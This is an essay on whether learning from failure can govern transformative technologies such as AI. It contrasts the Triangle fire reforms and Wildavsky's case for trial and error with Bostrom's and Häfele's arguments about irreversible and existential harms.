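# Learning from Failure as a Model for Managing Transformative Technology

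## What learning through failure means, and when it can work

Managing a new technology by learning from failure means using it before anyone has proved it safe, suffering some harm from it, and then changing the technology or the rules around it so that the harm does not happen again. Much of fire safety and aviation safety developed this way. Writers often compare the process to biological evolution, and some also recommend it for artificial intelligence (AI). A 1911 factory fire in New York illustrates what the process involves and what it needs to work.

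The Triangle Waist Company made women's blouses on the top three floors of the ten-storey Asch Building in Manhattan. On the afternoon of 25 March 1911, a fire broke out on the eighth floor, probably from a match or cigarette among the cloth scraps. Managers kept one of the two stairway doors locked to stop theft and unauthorised breaks. The only fire escape gave way under the people on it, and the fire department's ladders did not reach the burning floors. The fire killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women.

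Most of the danger was known before the Triangle fire, and Robinson and Robinson (2016) collect the warnings in *Tragedy, Outrage & Reform*. The city's fire chief, Edward Croker, had told the State Assembly about tall workshops with no means of escape. An expert who inspected the Triangle factory in 1909 advised a fire drill, but the owners never held one. Croker knew of no death in any building with sprinklers, but no law required factories to have them. Five months before the fire, a city fireman inspected the building and rated its stairs and fire escape "good". The locked door was already illegal, but the fine for a first conviction was only $50, according to Murray (2023) in *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire*.

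The legislature acted only after the deaths. On 30 June 1911 it created the Factory Investigating Commission, which could summon witnesses to testify under oath. The U.S. Department of Labor, in *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, counts 59 public hearings, 472 witnesses and 3,385 workplaces investigated. The commission's own list of the laws that followed has eight entries for 1912, twenty for 1913 and three for 1914. The list is available in a classroom edition, Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020). Some other counts are lower and some are higher. The laws covered fire drills, sprinklers, alarms, exits and the number of people a factory could hold, among other things.

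Many other states passed similar laws. Robinson and Robinson estimate that about 1,000 Americans a week died at work around 1911 and about 90 a week a century later, although the population had more than tripled. The 1911 figure matches a round number given at a protest rally days after the fire, but the comparison is still decent evidence that work became much safer. It is poor evidence of how much the fire laws contributed, because it covers every kind of work accident.

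Societies manage fire without making matches themselves safe. In *Which Future?*, a talk about the risks of advanced AI, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) observes that they change everything around the match: building materials, fire codes, surveillance for early signs of trouble, and the institutions that respond. Citing a 2017 study of the total cost of fire, Nielsen puts American spending on fire safety in 2014 at more than $300 billion. His description fits the New York laws well. Fire safety is a collective adaptation, and a factory owner could have achieved very little of it by buying better matches.

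### Selection and learning

The word "evolution" covers two different processes, and arguments about technology often slide from one to the other.

In selection, some variants in a population fail and disappear, and the survivors multiply because others copy them. If factories with locked doors burned down and went out of business, while factories with open doors carried on and newcomers imitated them, locked doors would become rare even if no owner worked out why. In learning, a single agent (a person, a firm, a government) experiences a failure, works out what went wrong and changes its own behaviour. One failure can be enough, but the agent has to survive it and draw the right conclusion.

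New York changed through learning and hardly at all through selection, as the company's fate shows. A jury acquitted the owners, Max Blanck and Isaac Harris, in December 1911. According to Murray, their insurer paid them about $400 per victim, while the families who sued settled for $75 per life lost. In 1913 the authorities arrested Blanck for locking a factory door during working hours, and he paid a $20 fine (Robinson and Robinson give $25). The firm stayed in business and kept the practice that had trapped its workers.

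Competition had not made safer factories the norm before the fire either, even though they could be profitable. Murray describes how Frances Perkins, a reformer who had watched the fire from the street and later became US Secretary of Labor, took the commissioners to see model factories that ran at a profit with high safety standards.

The State of New York learned, through its voters, reformers and legislators. The people who died could learn nothing, and Blanck, who was fined $20 in 1913 over a locked door, seems to have learned little. Legislators in other states adopted similar laws knowing what they were for. The result looked a little like selection, because one variant multiplied, but no state had to die out for the laws to spread.

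The difference between selection and learning matters most when there is only one of something. Selection can continue after a member of a population is lost, as long as others remain, whereas a learner must survive a failure to learn from it. A civilisation with no others to replace it therefore cannot rely on selection, and can learn only from the failures it survives.

### Terms

*Trial and error* means trying something before it is proven safe and correcting it after harm appears. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the opposite rule *trial without error*, which allows a new thing only once someone has shown it to be safe. Under that rule, garment workers could not have started work on the top floors of the Asch Building until someone had shown that several hundred people could get out.

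*Anticipation* means predicting a danger and stopping it before it does any damage. Croker had predicted deaths in tall workshops but lacked the power to prevent them, so his prediction alone did not amount to anticipation. *Resilience* is the capacity to absorb a harm, recover and be better prepared afterwards. A society can be strong in one and weak in the other, and New York in 1911 was much better at resilience than at anticipation.

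Nielsen recounts two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons that show the difference between a mistake people can learn from and one they can't. In 1946 physicists calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and they correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. The fallout killed people (how many is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Physicists could correct their mistake about lithium afterward, but if they had been wrong about nitrogen, nobody would have survived to correct the error.

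*Irreversible harm* is damage that nobody can undo with any acceptable effort or within any relevant time. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so the term needs a scale, which in debates about technology is usually a whole society or ecosystem. The most extreme case is *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term "existential risk" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *transformative technology* is one whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A technology can be transformative without posing an existential risk, and the hard cases are technologies that might both transform society and pose such a risk.

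### Five conditions

People learn a great deal from some failures but nothing from many others. For people to learn from a failure, the harm must be survivable, visible, timely, transferable and correctable. These five conditions are this reference's own summary, not a standard test from the literature.

A harm is *survivable* if it leaves someone able to learn from it. The fire killed roughly a quarter of the about 600 people at work in the factory that day. For each person killed, it was *ruin*, a loss after which no further trial is possible. The city, the legislature, the unions and the fire department survived and changed the rules. It is therefore worth asking for whom a harm is survivable, since the people who bear it may not be the people who learn from it.

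To be *visible*, a harm must attract notice and have a traceable cause. The Triangle fire was an extreme case. Crowds watched workers jump from the windows, and investigators later recovered a charred piece of the ninth-floor door with its bolt still out. The commission's first report, excerpted in Mission US's *Factory Safety Report, 1912* (2020), contrasts fires, whose effects are "visible and immediate", with bad air and long hours, which "work unnoticed" and take a very great toll. The commission eventually investigated both kinds of harm, but it would not have been set up without the fire.

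Visibility is not enough, however. The Iroquois Theater fire of 1903 killed 602 people, four times as many as the Triangle fire, and no comparable reform followed. Robinson and Robinson think it is too easy to explain this by saying that the theatre deaths took place out of sight. They give more weight to politics, because by 1911 the Progressive movement had led ordinary Americans to expect that government could prevent such disasters. This historical judgement is hard to test, but if it is right, a public learns from a disaster partly because it already believes that disasters are avoidable.

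A harm is *timely* if it appears before the next larger trial begins. The danger of a locked door becomes clear within minutes of a fire starting. Poisons take longer to show their effects. The U.S. Department of Labor notes that in the chemical plants the commission visited, acute poisoning was uncommon and delayed, while chronic sickness was more frequent. The laws took a year or two, and people died because of the delay. New York City's fire department had identified more than 200 factories where a similar fire could happen, and in July 1913 a clothing factory in Binghamton, in the same state, burned down and killed 31 people. Fortunately, factories were much the same size in 1913 as in 1911, so the problem did not outgrow the people working on it, which is not true of every technology.

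*Transfer* is the degree to which a lesson from one failure prevents a different or larger one, and a harm is *transferable* if its lesson still holds for the next trial. The lesson of the 1911 factory fire transferred well to other factories but badly to other kinds of building. In 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub killed 492 people, and bodies piled up behind doors that opened inward, a danger that fires had exposed even before 1911. After a fire at Atlanta's Winecoff Hotel killed 119 people in 1946, officials extended to hotels rules that already applied to many other buildings. In 1958 a school fire killed 92 children and three nuns, and the head of the National Fire Protection Association found in it "only old lessons that tragically went unheeded". Robinson and Robinson conclude that each step forward required a new tragedy. Transfer should have been easy in these cases, because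 fire behaves in much the same way in a factory, a nightclub and a school.

Finally, a harm is *correctable* if it leaves people able to change course. The physical changes were not very difficult, since an owner could unlock a door or fit sprinklers and still have a factory. After the 1958 fire, some 16,500 older American schools met new safety codes within a year. Political change was harder. Employers attacked New York's new laws as costly and unfair, and their allies in the legislature passed many bills to weaken them, of which only the governor's veto stopped all but one. *Working Lives* (New York State Archives, 1989) records that the legislature also rejected the commission's proposal for a minimum wage. The state had no wage legislation until 1933. The safety laws were also weakly enforced, which Robinson and Robinson see as a bargain, since the politicians who backed the laws still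 needed the support of business owners.

The commission had expected something like this. In its 1912 report, it warned against relying on a "spasmodic awakening", because conditions relapse once the cause of the alarm has gone, and it asked for permanent legislation instead. So even for fire, somebody had to write the lesson down, defend it and pay inspectors to apply it.

### The question and two answers

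Can learning through failure, which made factories safer, also manage a transformative technology, particularly advanced AI, when the worst outcomes might leave nobody able to learn? Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by trying things and learning from their mistakes, and that a society that waits for proof of safety gives up both the benefits of new technology and the resilience that experience builds. Bostrom, by contrast, has argued that trial and error cannot work against existential catastrophe because there is no second trial, so people have to foresee such dangers and prevent them the first time.

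## The argument that societies become safer by making mistakes

Wildavsky, who taught political science at the University of California, Berkeley, set out his case in full in *Searching for Safety* (1988), but he had defended its central idea nine years earlier. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" when a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Four days later he wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to explain why he had not changed his mind.

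In his letter *Trial Without Error* (1979), Wildavsky argued that people cannot learn without errors, and that anyone who must know the outcome before acting can do nothing new. The steam engine would never have met that requirement. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve as people use them and find and remove the faults. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain. Wildavsky added that he was not advocating nuclear power, and that he would expect it to lose to its competitors if it proved more dangerous at a similar cost.

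### The argument step by step

The book turns this into a general theory of safety. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee all the dangers that lie ahead, whether people adopt a new technology or refuse it.
2. Safety and danger come in the same objects and the same acts, so people can rarely remove the danger and keep the safety.
3. Forbidding a trial therefore also forgoes the safety that the trial would have brought.
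4. When a danger comes as a surprise, people cope with it by drawing on general capacity, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation.
5. Societies build up that capacity through many separate trials, some of which fail.

Wildavsky concludes that a society which allows trials and corrects its errors will usually end up safer than one that demands proof of safety first.

He uses the jogger's dilemma to show that a single act can be both safe and dangerous. The economist John Semmens explains the dilemma in a 1989 *Book Review* for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank. A person is more likely to die during an hour of running than an hour of rest, because exertion strains the body. Over the years, though, exercise tends to make people healthier and lengthen their lives, so someone who always refuses the extra risk will be less safe in the long run. Semmens adds that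 the right choice depends on the runner and the weather, which he takes as a reason to leave such decisions to individuals.

Forbidding a trial can also kill people, although the victims are harder to identify. If a regulator holds back a new drug for ten years of testing, nobody suffers its side effects in that time, but some patients die whom the drug would have saved.

The last premise rests on what Wildavsky called the "rule of sacrifice," the idea that the whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. An economy adapts partly because firms go bankrupt, which is why Wildavsky opposed state rescues of large firms. This process is closer to selection than to learning, since the firm that fails need not learn anything. Wildavsky added that spreading risk over many parts works only if one part can fail without disabling its backups. The sociologist James Short (1990),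 in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, calls that condition critical because failures can spread through large and tightly connected systems.

Short doesn't dispute the premises about foresight and about the mixing of safety and danger, and it is hard to see why anyone would. But they don't establish Wildavsky's conclusion. If safety and danger come together, forbidding a trial forgoes some safety and avoids some danger, and we can't tell from the premises which is larger. Wildavsky argues from history that society has become safer while new hazards kept arriving, so the new things must on balance have added more safety than danger.

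Short thinks Wildavsky's argument goes too far. Many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had just discovered, and some of the improvement in safety came from public health monitoring by governments more active than Wildavsky would have liked. Rising life expectancy is good evidence that past trials, taken together, did more good than harm, but it is much weaker evidence about a trial unlike any of them.

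### Whether richer is always safer

The premise about general capacity depends heavily on the claim that richer societies are safer. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that between 1870 and 1970 every increase in wealth came with a corresponding increase in safety from accident and disease, "except possibly at the highest levels". A 1981 version adds figures from the United Kingdom, where people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. The book also compares two earthquakes, as Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* recounts. A 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles killed few people, while a slightly weaker one the following year in Managua, in much poorer Nicaragua, killed thousands.

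*Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites a calculation by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces the risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because manufacturing work causes few deaths. The article puts the death rate from such work at 3 per 100,000 a year, against 840 per 100,000 from all causes for the whole American population. Removing the workplace deaths would barely change the man's chances, so the pay rise needs only a very small effect on his health to match it.

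In a friendly review of *Searching for Safety* (1988) for the *Cato Journal*, Martin Katzman agreed that growing wealth had made societies safer on average but questioned whether a little more wealth would still help. Relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada, which Katzman blamed on the stress, sedentary work, rich food and alcohol that can come with money. He also noted that Wildavsky had not separated the effect of being rich from that of ranking above other people. The British figures cannot separate the two effects, because they compare rich and poor within one country.

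A more serious difficulty is that wealth also creates some dangers. Katzman mentions nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microorganisms and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators) as technologies that a pessimist might say it is too early to judge. Short worries that the damage done to the biosphere over centuries of industrial growth may be nearing a point beyond which the biosphere cannot recover. If growth increases both the capacity to absorb shocks and the size of the largest possible shock, its net effect depends on which increases faster, and we cannot tell that from average life expectancy.

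Wildavsky reasonably replies that rich societies are also rich in science and so better at discovering the effects of what they have done. The case of CFCs partly supports him. In 1974 two chemists at a Californian university warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. But they anticipated the damage from theory and laboratory data before anyone had observed it, which supports Short's complaint that Wildavsky gives too much credit to experience and too little to basic science.

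### When Wildavsky prefers anticipation

Wildavsky did not oppose all anticipation. He wrote in the letter that leaving everything to resilience would overload it, and that the real choice is how to balance the two. In the book, as Short reports, he prefers anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If only one of these holds, he wants more resilience and less anticipation, because a preventive measure may do more harm than good. Wildavsky and Wildavsky state the requirements slightly more fully, saying that people need to know what the harm would be and how likely it is, and to have a remedy that works without making things worse.

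Fire safety in 1911 arguably met those requirements, since New York's fire chief already knew the danger and a remedy. So Wildavsky could have supported a sprinkler law before the Triangle fire without contradicting his theory, and the fire is a poor example of the dangers he thought people have to discover by trial.

The exception in the book depends on how much people know, not on how bad the harm would be. Wildavsky does consider severity in the 1979 letter, where he proposes guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the others after they occur. But he rejects the idea that a prudent society should be especially careful about the worst outcomes. He argues that a proper risk assessment already weights the probability of each outcome by how awful it would be, so anyone who then says "let's be conservative" is counting the awfulness twice.

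This is a fair point about ordinary losses that can be estimated well. But Wildavsky also holds that such estimates are usually bad, especially for new dangers. If so, the assessment he relies on may have missed or badly misjudged the worst outcome. A margin of caution is then a response to ignorance and need not be double counting. Bostrom's objection goes further, since a loss that ends all further trials differs in kind from a very large loss.

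Elsewhere in the letter, Wildavsky argues that no country should rely on a single source of energy, and says he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He thought strict safety rules could reduce variety. Small organisations cannot afford to guard against every conceivable danger, so they drop out, leaving the risk concentrated in a few large organisations that all respond in the same way. Surprises may then become rarer, but each is more likely to be catastrophic. By this reasoning, an industry's concentration matters as much as how heavily the government regulates it.

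### Popper and Holling

These ideas go back to the philosophy of Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper opposed "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society according to a plan, and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which reforms one institution at a time. He argued that people learn more from small reforms. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and a mistake may be too large to undo. The 1979 letter does not mention Popper, but Wildavsky describes science as the rejection of failed theories and democracy as a way to remove bad officials, much as Popper did.

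The ecological basis for this argument is a 1973 paper by C. S. Holling, which distinguished stability from resilience. A *stable* system fluctuates little and returns quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, while a *resilient* one can absorb a disturbance and persist, even if its populations swing widely. Populations in harsh, changeable climates tended to fluctuate a great deal but survive extremes, whereas those in mild climates stayed more constant and coped less well with shocks. According to Hidden Cove, Wildavsky concluded from this that a society that suppresses every disturbance may lose its ability to handle one.

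People who apply Holling's idea to politics can easily overlook his warning that resilience has limits. In his account, a system pushed beyond those limits can settle into a different state and stay there. Some fish populations in the Great Lakes, for example, collapsed and did not recover when fishing eased.

### Protecting against the worst outcome first

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) share Wildavsky's belief in learning from error but think some technologies are badly suited to plain trial and error. A single trial may expose an entire continent or the whole planet. Some errors are partly or wholly irreversible, such as contaminating groundwater that takes centuries to renew itself. Evidence of harm can be slow to appear, and for the insecticide DDT it took about 25 years. With more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use, regulators may also miss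 an error because they are looking elsewhere. Such harms may fail one or more of the five conditions by not being survivable, correctable, timely or visible.

Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless found that the United States had avoided the catastrophes that these features would lead one to expect. They had assumed that regulators had bungled the job, and were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process, although nobody had written it down as a system and regulators often applied it badly. It has five elements:

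1. *Protect against the worst.* Prevent the possible catastrophe where that can be done, and limit the damage in case prevention fails.
2. *Err on the side of caution.* While the size of the danger is uncertain, assume the worst instead of the most likely.
3. *Test.* Look for errors actively, before they appear in ordinary use.
4. *Set priorities.* Study the most important risks first, since nobody can study them all.
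5. *Learn from experience.* Watch what happens and correct the policy.

As regulators learn more, they can relax precautions that prove needless and tighten those that prove too weak. For example, the strict early rules for recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another, were loosened as experiments continued without known harm. This strategy differs from trial without error because it lets trials go ahead, but regulators limit the harm that the first error can do. They do not have to foresee every cause of failure, because a measure that limits damage can work against causes that nobody has thought of.

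Morone and Woodhouse's history of pesticides shows how much harm a good test can prevent. In the late nineteenth century, American beekeepers complained that farmers' new sprays were killing their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it in the usual way and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchard owners quickly complied.

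Some early tests of arsenic in the soil gave cause for concern, but reassuring ones got more attention, and arsenic sprays plainly improved the harvest. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that long delays slowed learning about pesticides without preventing it. That seems right about the search for safer pesticides but less so about the land, since parts of the Mississippi Valley still had enough arsenic in the soil to spoil rice crops when they wrote.

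They caution that the American record might reflect luck, or that some harms may not have shown up yet. They leave out military technology, deliberate harm, and other countries. The last omission matters because in 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. Whatever American regulators had learned about dangerous chemicals did not protect people living near an American company's plant abroad.

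### Collingridge's dilemma

Learning from experience also assumes that people can still change course once they have learned. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, questioned this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

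Cars are a familiar example, since Americans put millions of polluting ones on the road before they started to clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives a reason why this pattern is common. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, who will defend them, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone, so few people organise against them at the start.

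Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Such choices leave other options open, and their errors come to light quickly and cost little to fix. A country unsure about a new source of power might build small plants and keep its other sources running, instead of committing to a few giant plants that take a decade to finish. This approach still takes some foresight, because somebody has to pay for the spare options before knowing whether they will be needed, and a firm racing its competitors has little reason to pay for them.

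Technological risks have proved easier to control since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many of them well, particularly where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits pollutants whose behavior regulators understand. Control has been harder where the causes of harm are newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. Even in the successful cases, letting regulation lag behind and then catch up works only if natural systems do not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

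### The argument applied to AI

Several writers now apply Wildavsky's reasoning to AI policy. *Searching for Safety* inspired policy analyst Adam Thierer's defence of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025).

*Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* (Thierer, 2020), a general defence of innovation, argues that people adapt to new technologies through constant experiment, and that stopping technological change would ruin the species. One of Thierer's examples is Google Glass, the $1,500 "smart glasses" that Google launched in 2013. Critics thought the device creepy and a threat to privacy, and Google withdrew it from ordinary consumers within two years, although Thierer allows that the price may also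 have put buyers off. This was an easy case for trial and error because the objections came quickly, the harm was slight and the company could stop selling the product.

Thierer allows for exceptions. He asks people who want to slow or stop a technology to demonstrate that the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. On a natural reading, any one of these would be enough, so the list is quite generous, but demonstrating the harm is demanding. Wildavsky complained that proving a technology harmless is hugely expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. Proving that an unprecedented technology will cause a catastrophe may be just as hard, since the most convincing proof would be the catastrophe itself. So when a danger is new, whether the technology is restricted depends largely on who has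 to provide the proof.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Wildavsky's principles to SB 1047 in *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024). The California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, concerned the safety of large AI models. The institute argues that society has to search for safety, and objects that the bill assumed a government committee could choose the right measures. It also claims that progress in AI and progress in AI safety cannot be separated, and that because parts of a system must face risks, open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy.

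The warning about committees is sensible, but SB 1047 fell well short of requiring trial without error. It asked developers to take reasonable care against very severe harms, not to prove their models safe. The argument for open-source AI is mixed. Many independent users will find more faults than one company, and they add the variety that Wildavsky wanted. But a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cannot take them back if someone later finds a dangerous fault, so the choice is hard to correct by Collingridge's standard. The rule of sacrifice also requires that a failure stay within the part that took the risk, which is not guaranteed for software that anyone can copy.

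Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, defends a much stronger position, the *proactionary principle*. The philosopher Max More proposed it as a rival to the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. In an essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' website, Fuller complains that Bostrom treats risk "as a threat rather than as an opportunity". He wants us to imagine that some disasters have already happened and redesign the world so that people could carry on afterwards. His model is Herman Kahn, an American strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller credits such planning with several benefits, including the internet, though how much fear of nuclear attack contributed to the internet is disputed.

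Preparing for disasters that may never come is often worthwhile, and Wildavsky would surely have agreed, but Fuller's case for welcoming upheaval requires much more than that. He sets extinction aside by saying that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everyone. He does not argue for this estimate, and even if it is correct, it would not make extinction a negligible risk. He then measures success largely by whether people, perhaps of the next generation, come to see the changes as good, though he concedes that those who do not survive the transition might disagree.

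### Who pays for the lessons

Wildavsky did not go that far. As AEI points out, he denied that the rule of sacrifice requires particular people to give up life or limb for the collective. But trials do injure and kill particular people, whether or not the theory requires it. The workers who died in the Triangle fire had not agreed to a trial of locked doors, and they gained nothing from the laws that followed. Short's sharpest criticism is that Wildavsky considers total benefits and harms but says little about who receives them, a bias Wildavsky acknowledged.

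The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a way to take this seriously without demanding proof of safety. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) starts from a view close to Wildavsky's, that nobody can predict all the social effects of a new technology. He concludes that introducing one is a social experiment and should follow the principles that govern experiments on human subjects: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just.

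The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) uses the iPhone to illustrate the idea that launching a technology is an experiment on society. Smartphones changed daily life for a large part of humanity, yet nobody required a trial before their launch. A new cancer drug would have undergone about a decade of tests on animals and people. If a launch is an experiment, somebody should at least monitor the results and be able to stop it. Without monitoring, society bears any harm from the experiment and may not learn from it.

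Consent is harder to carry over from medicine. Patients can decline to join a drug trial, but people cannot easily opt out of a society that a technology has changed. If everyone affected had to agree, any one person could block anything new, which would again amount to trial without error. A workable rule would need some collective form of consent, such as a decision by an elected body, and some people would then bear risks they voted against.

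Wildavsky replied in the 1979 letter that refusing a technology also imposes risks on people who did not choose them. If a country gives up a cheap source of energy, poor people lose the most, in health as well as in income. He therefore thought the question was who should bear which risks, since no policy spares everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who regards a ban as harmless. But if the question is who bears which risks, showing that society as a whole gains is not enough.

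Katzman suggests compensating victims. He writes that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people but concentrate their harm on a few, and that spreading the financial loss can make them more acceptable. He is surprised that Wildavsky attacks tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, because it is a major American institution for spreading such losses. Wildavsky objected that courts had moved from punishing negligence towards strict liability, which applies even when nobody was careless. He argued that this shift made firms so afraid of lawsuits that they withheld useful products, and that it diverted money that could have paid for safety.

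The older law he preferred did little for many victims, including the Triangle families. Short cites a historian who blames it for much of the callousness of the nineteenth century. Better courts and insurance could make compensation fairer when a harm is limited and its cause is known. They could do much less after a disaster that bankrupted the insurers or killed the people owed compensation.

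## The argument that some mistakes cannot be learned from

Wildavsky's argument depends on people surviving an error so that they can correct it. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that one class of dangers would leave no survivors. He sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A danger is *endurable* if the people it strikes can recover or find ways to cope, and *terminal* if it kills or permanently cripples them. A genocide can be terminal for a people, while a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, is endurable for humanity as a whole. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal.

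Bostrom argues that people learned to cope with danger through long experience with wild animals, poisonous food, earthquakes, plagues, car accidents, Bhopal, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and two world wars. Humanity survived all of these and faced most kinds more than once. It has had no such practice with existential catastrophes and can't get any, since the first would also be the last. Bostrom therefore rejects the reactive approach, which he describes as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience".

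That leaves prevention, which he expects people to find hard. People cannot rely on fear to judge a disaster that nobody has witnessed. Protection against extinction also benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little. Even a correct prediction may achieve nothing. Bostrom notes that observers predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Croker's warnings similarly did not protect the workers in the Asch Building.

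The argument is sound, but it shows only that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. It leaves open whether people can learn about one beforehand from smaller mistakes. In a footnote, Bostrom partly concedes that they can, since impacts by small meteors help to estimate the probability of a species-destroying one. But he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent.

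One of Bostrom's own examples looks like a precedent, though, because a small error taught people about a much larger danger. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain did not affect people, but it suggested that someone could make smallpox deadlier in a similar way. But as Bostrom points out, the researchers soon published their work in the open scientific literature, where anyone who wanted to cause the larger disaster could learn from it too.

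In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Burton restates the problem using ideas from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Because errors are harmful, animals and people "learn to learn" by forming habits that work for a whole class of problems, instead of solving each new one from scratch. For existential risks, people need to form such habits without first making the errors that usually produce them.

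Burton also objects that when Bostrom sorts catastrophes into types and considers how probable each one is, he encourages people to picture a single event that either happens or doesn't. Most catastrophes complete a process that has been under way for some time. An asteroid is on its path long before it hits the Earth, and people who watch the path might be able to change it. A few dangers would come without warning (Bostrom's list includes the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and someone switches it off). But where there is a process, people may be able to learn something before it ends.

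### Testing a reactor in parts

In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), almost thirty years before Bostrom, the reactor engineer Wolf Häfele rejected that approach in his own field for a similar reason. Häfele had long promoted nuclear power, but he thought the consequences of learning reactor safety by trial and error would be too far-reaching for any country, and that "eventually even the globe itself is too small".

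Reactor engineers therefore test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately, then infer how the whole plant would behave. This inference depends on assumptions about how the parts interact. Testing larger units requires fewer assumptions, but the results generalize less. A test of an entire plant shows little more than that one device worked at one place and time. Backup systems can reduce the estimated chance of an accident below any chosen level, but never to zero, because nobody can measure every condition in which a real machine will run. Häfele coined the word "hypotheticality" for the domain beyond that limit, where people argue about accidents that experience can neither confirm nor rule out.

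Häfele proposed formal debate as a substitute for the missing trials. In an American licensing procedure, designers had to defend a particular plant against opponents over several rounds, with deadlines. He had earlier consulted members of licensing bodies privately and found that much less useful. He saw the arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as a similar case, because neither side could learn about nuclear war by trying it. Debate can expose bad reasoning, but it can't supply a fact that none of the participants know. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, could have debated at length without discovering how their lithium would behave.

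Experience can also fail to settle disputes about harms far smaller than a reactor accident. Häfele describes one over the radiation that power stations release in normal use. The American limit had been 170 millirem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. If all 200 million Americans received that much, and if the harm were proportional to the dose, about 4,000 more of them would get cancer each year. At the new limit of 5 millirem, the figure would be 120. But the experimental evidence came from doses about ten thousand times higher, and Americans already developed some 300,000 cancers a year. Nobody could have picked out 120 extra cases among so many, so waiting to see what happened would not have shown whether the harm existed.

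Häfele's claim about reactors is weaker than Bostrom's claim about extinction. Häfele calls trial and error *unacceptable*, while Bostrom calls it *unworkable*. Bostrom includes Chernobyl in his list of disasters that have shaped how people manage risk. A society can still learn from a dreadful reactor accident, so Häfele and Wildavsky disagree mainly about how much harm is worth accepting for the lesson.

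### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extended his argument to catastrophes short of extinction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

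According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the world's present one:

1. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
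2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination, especially when national security is at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

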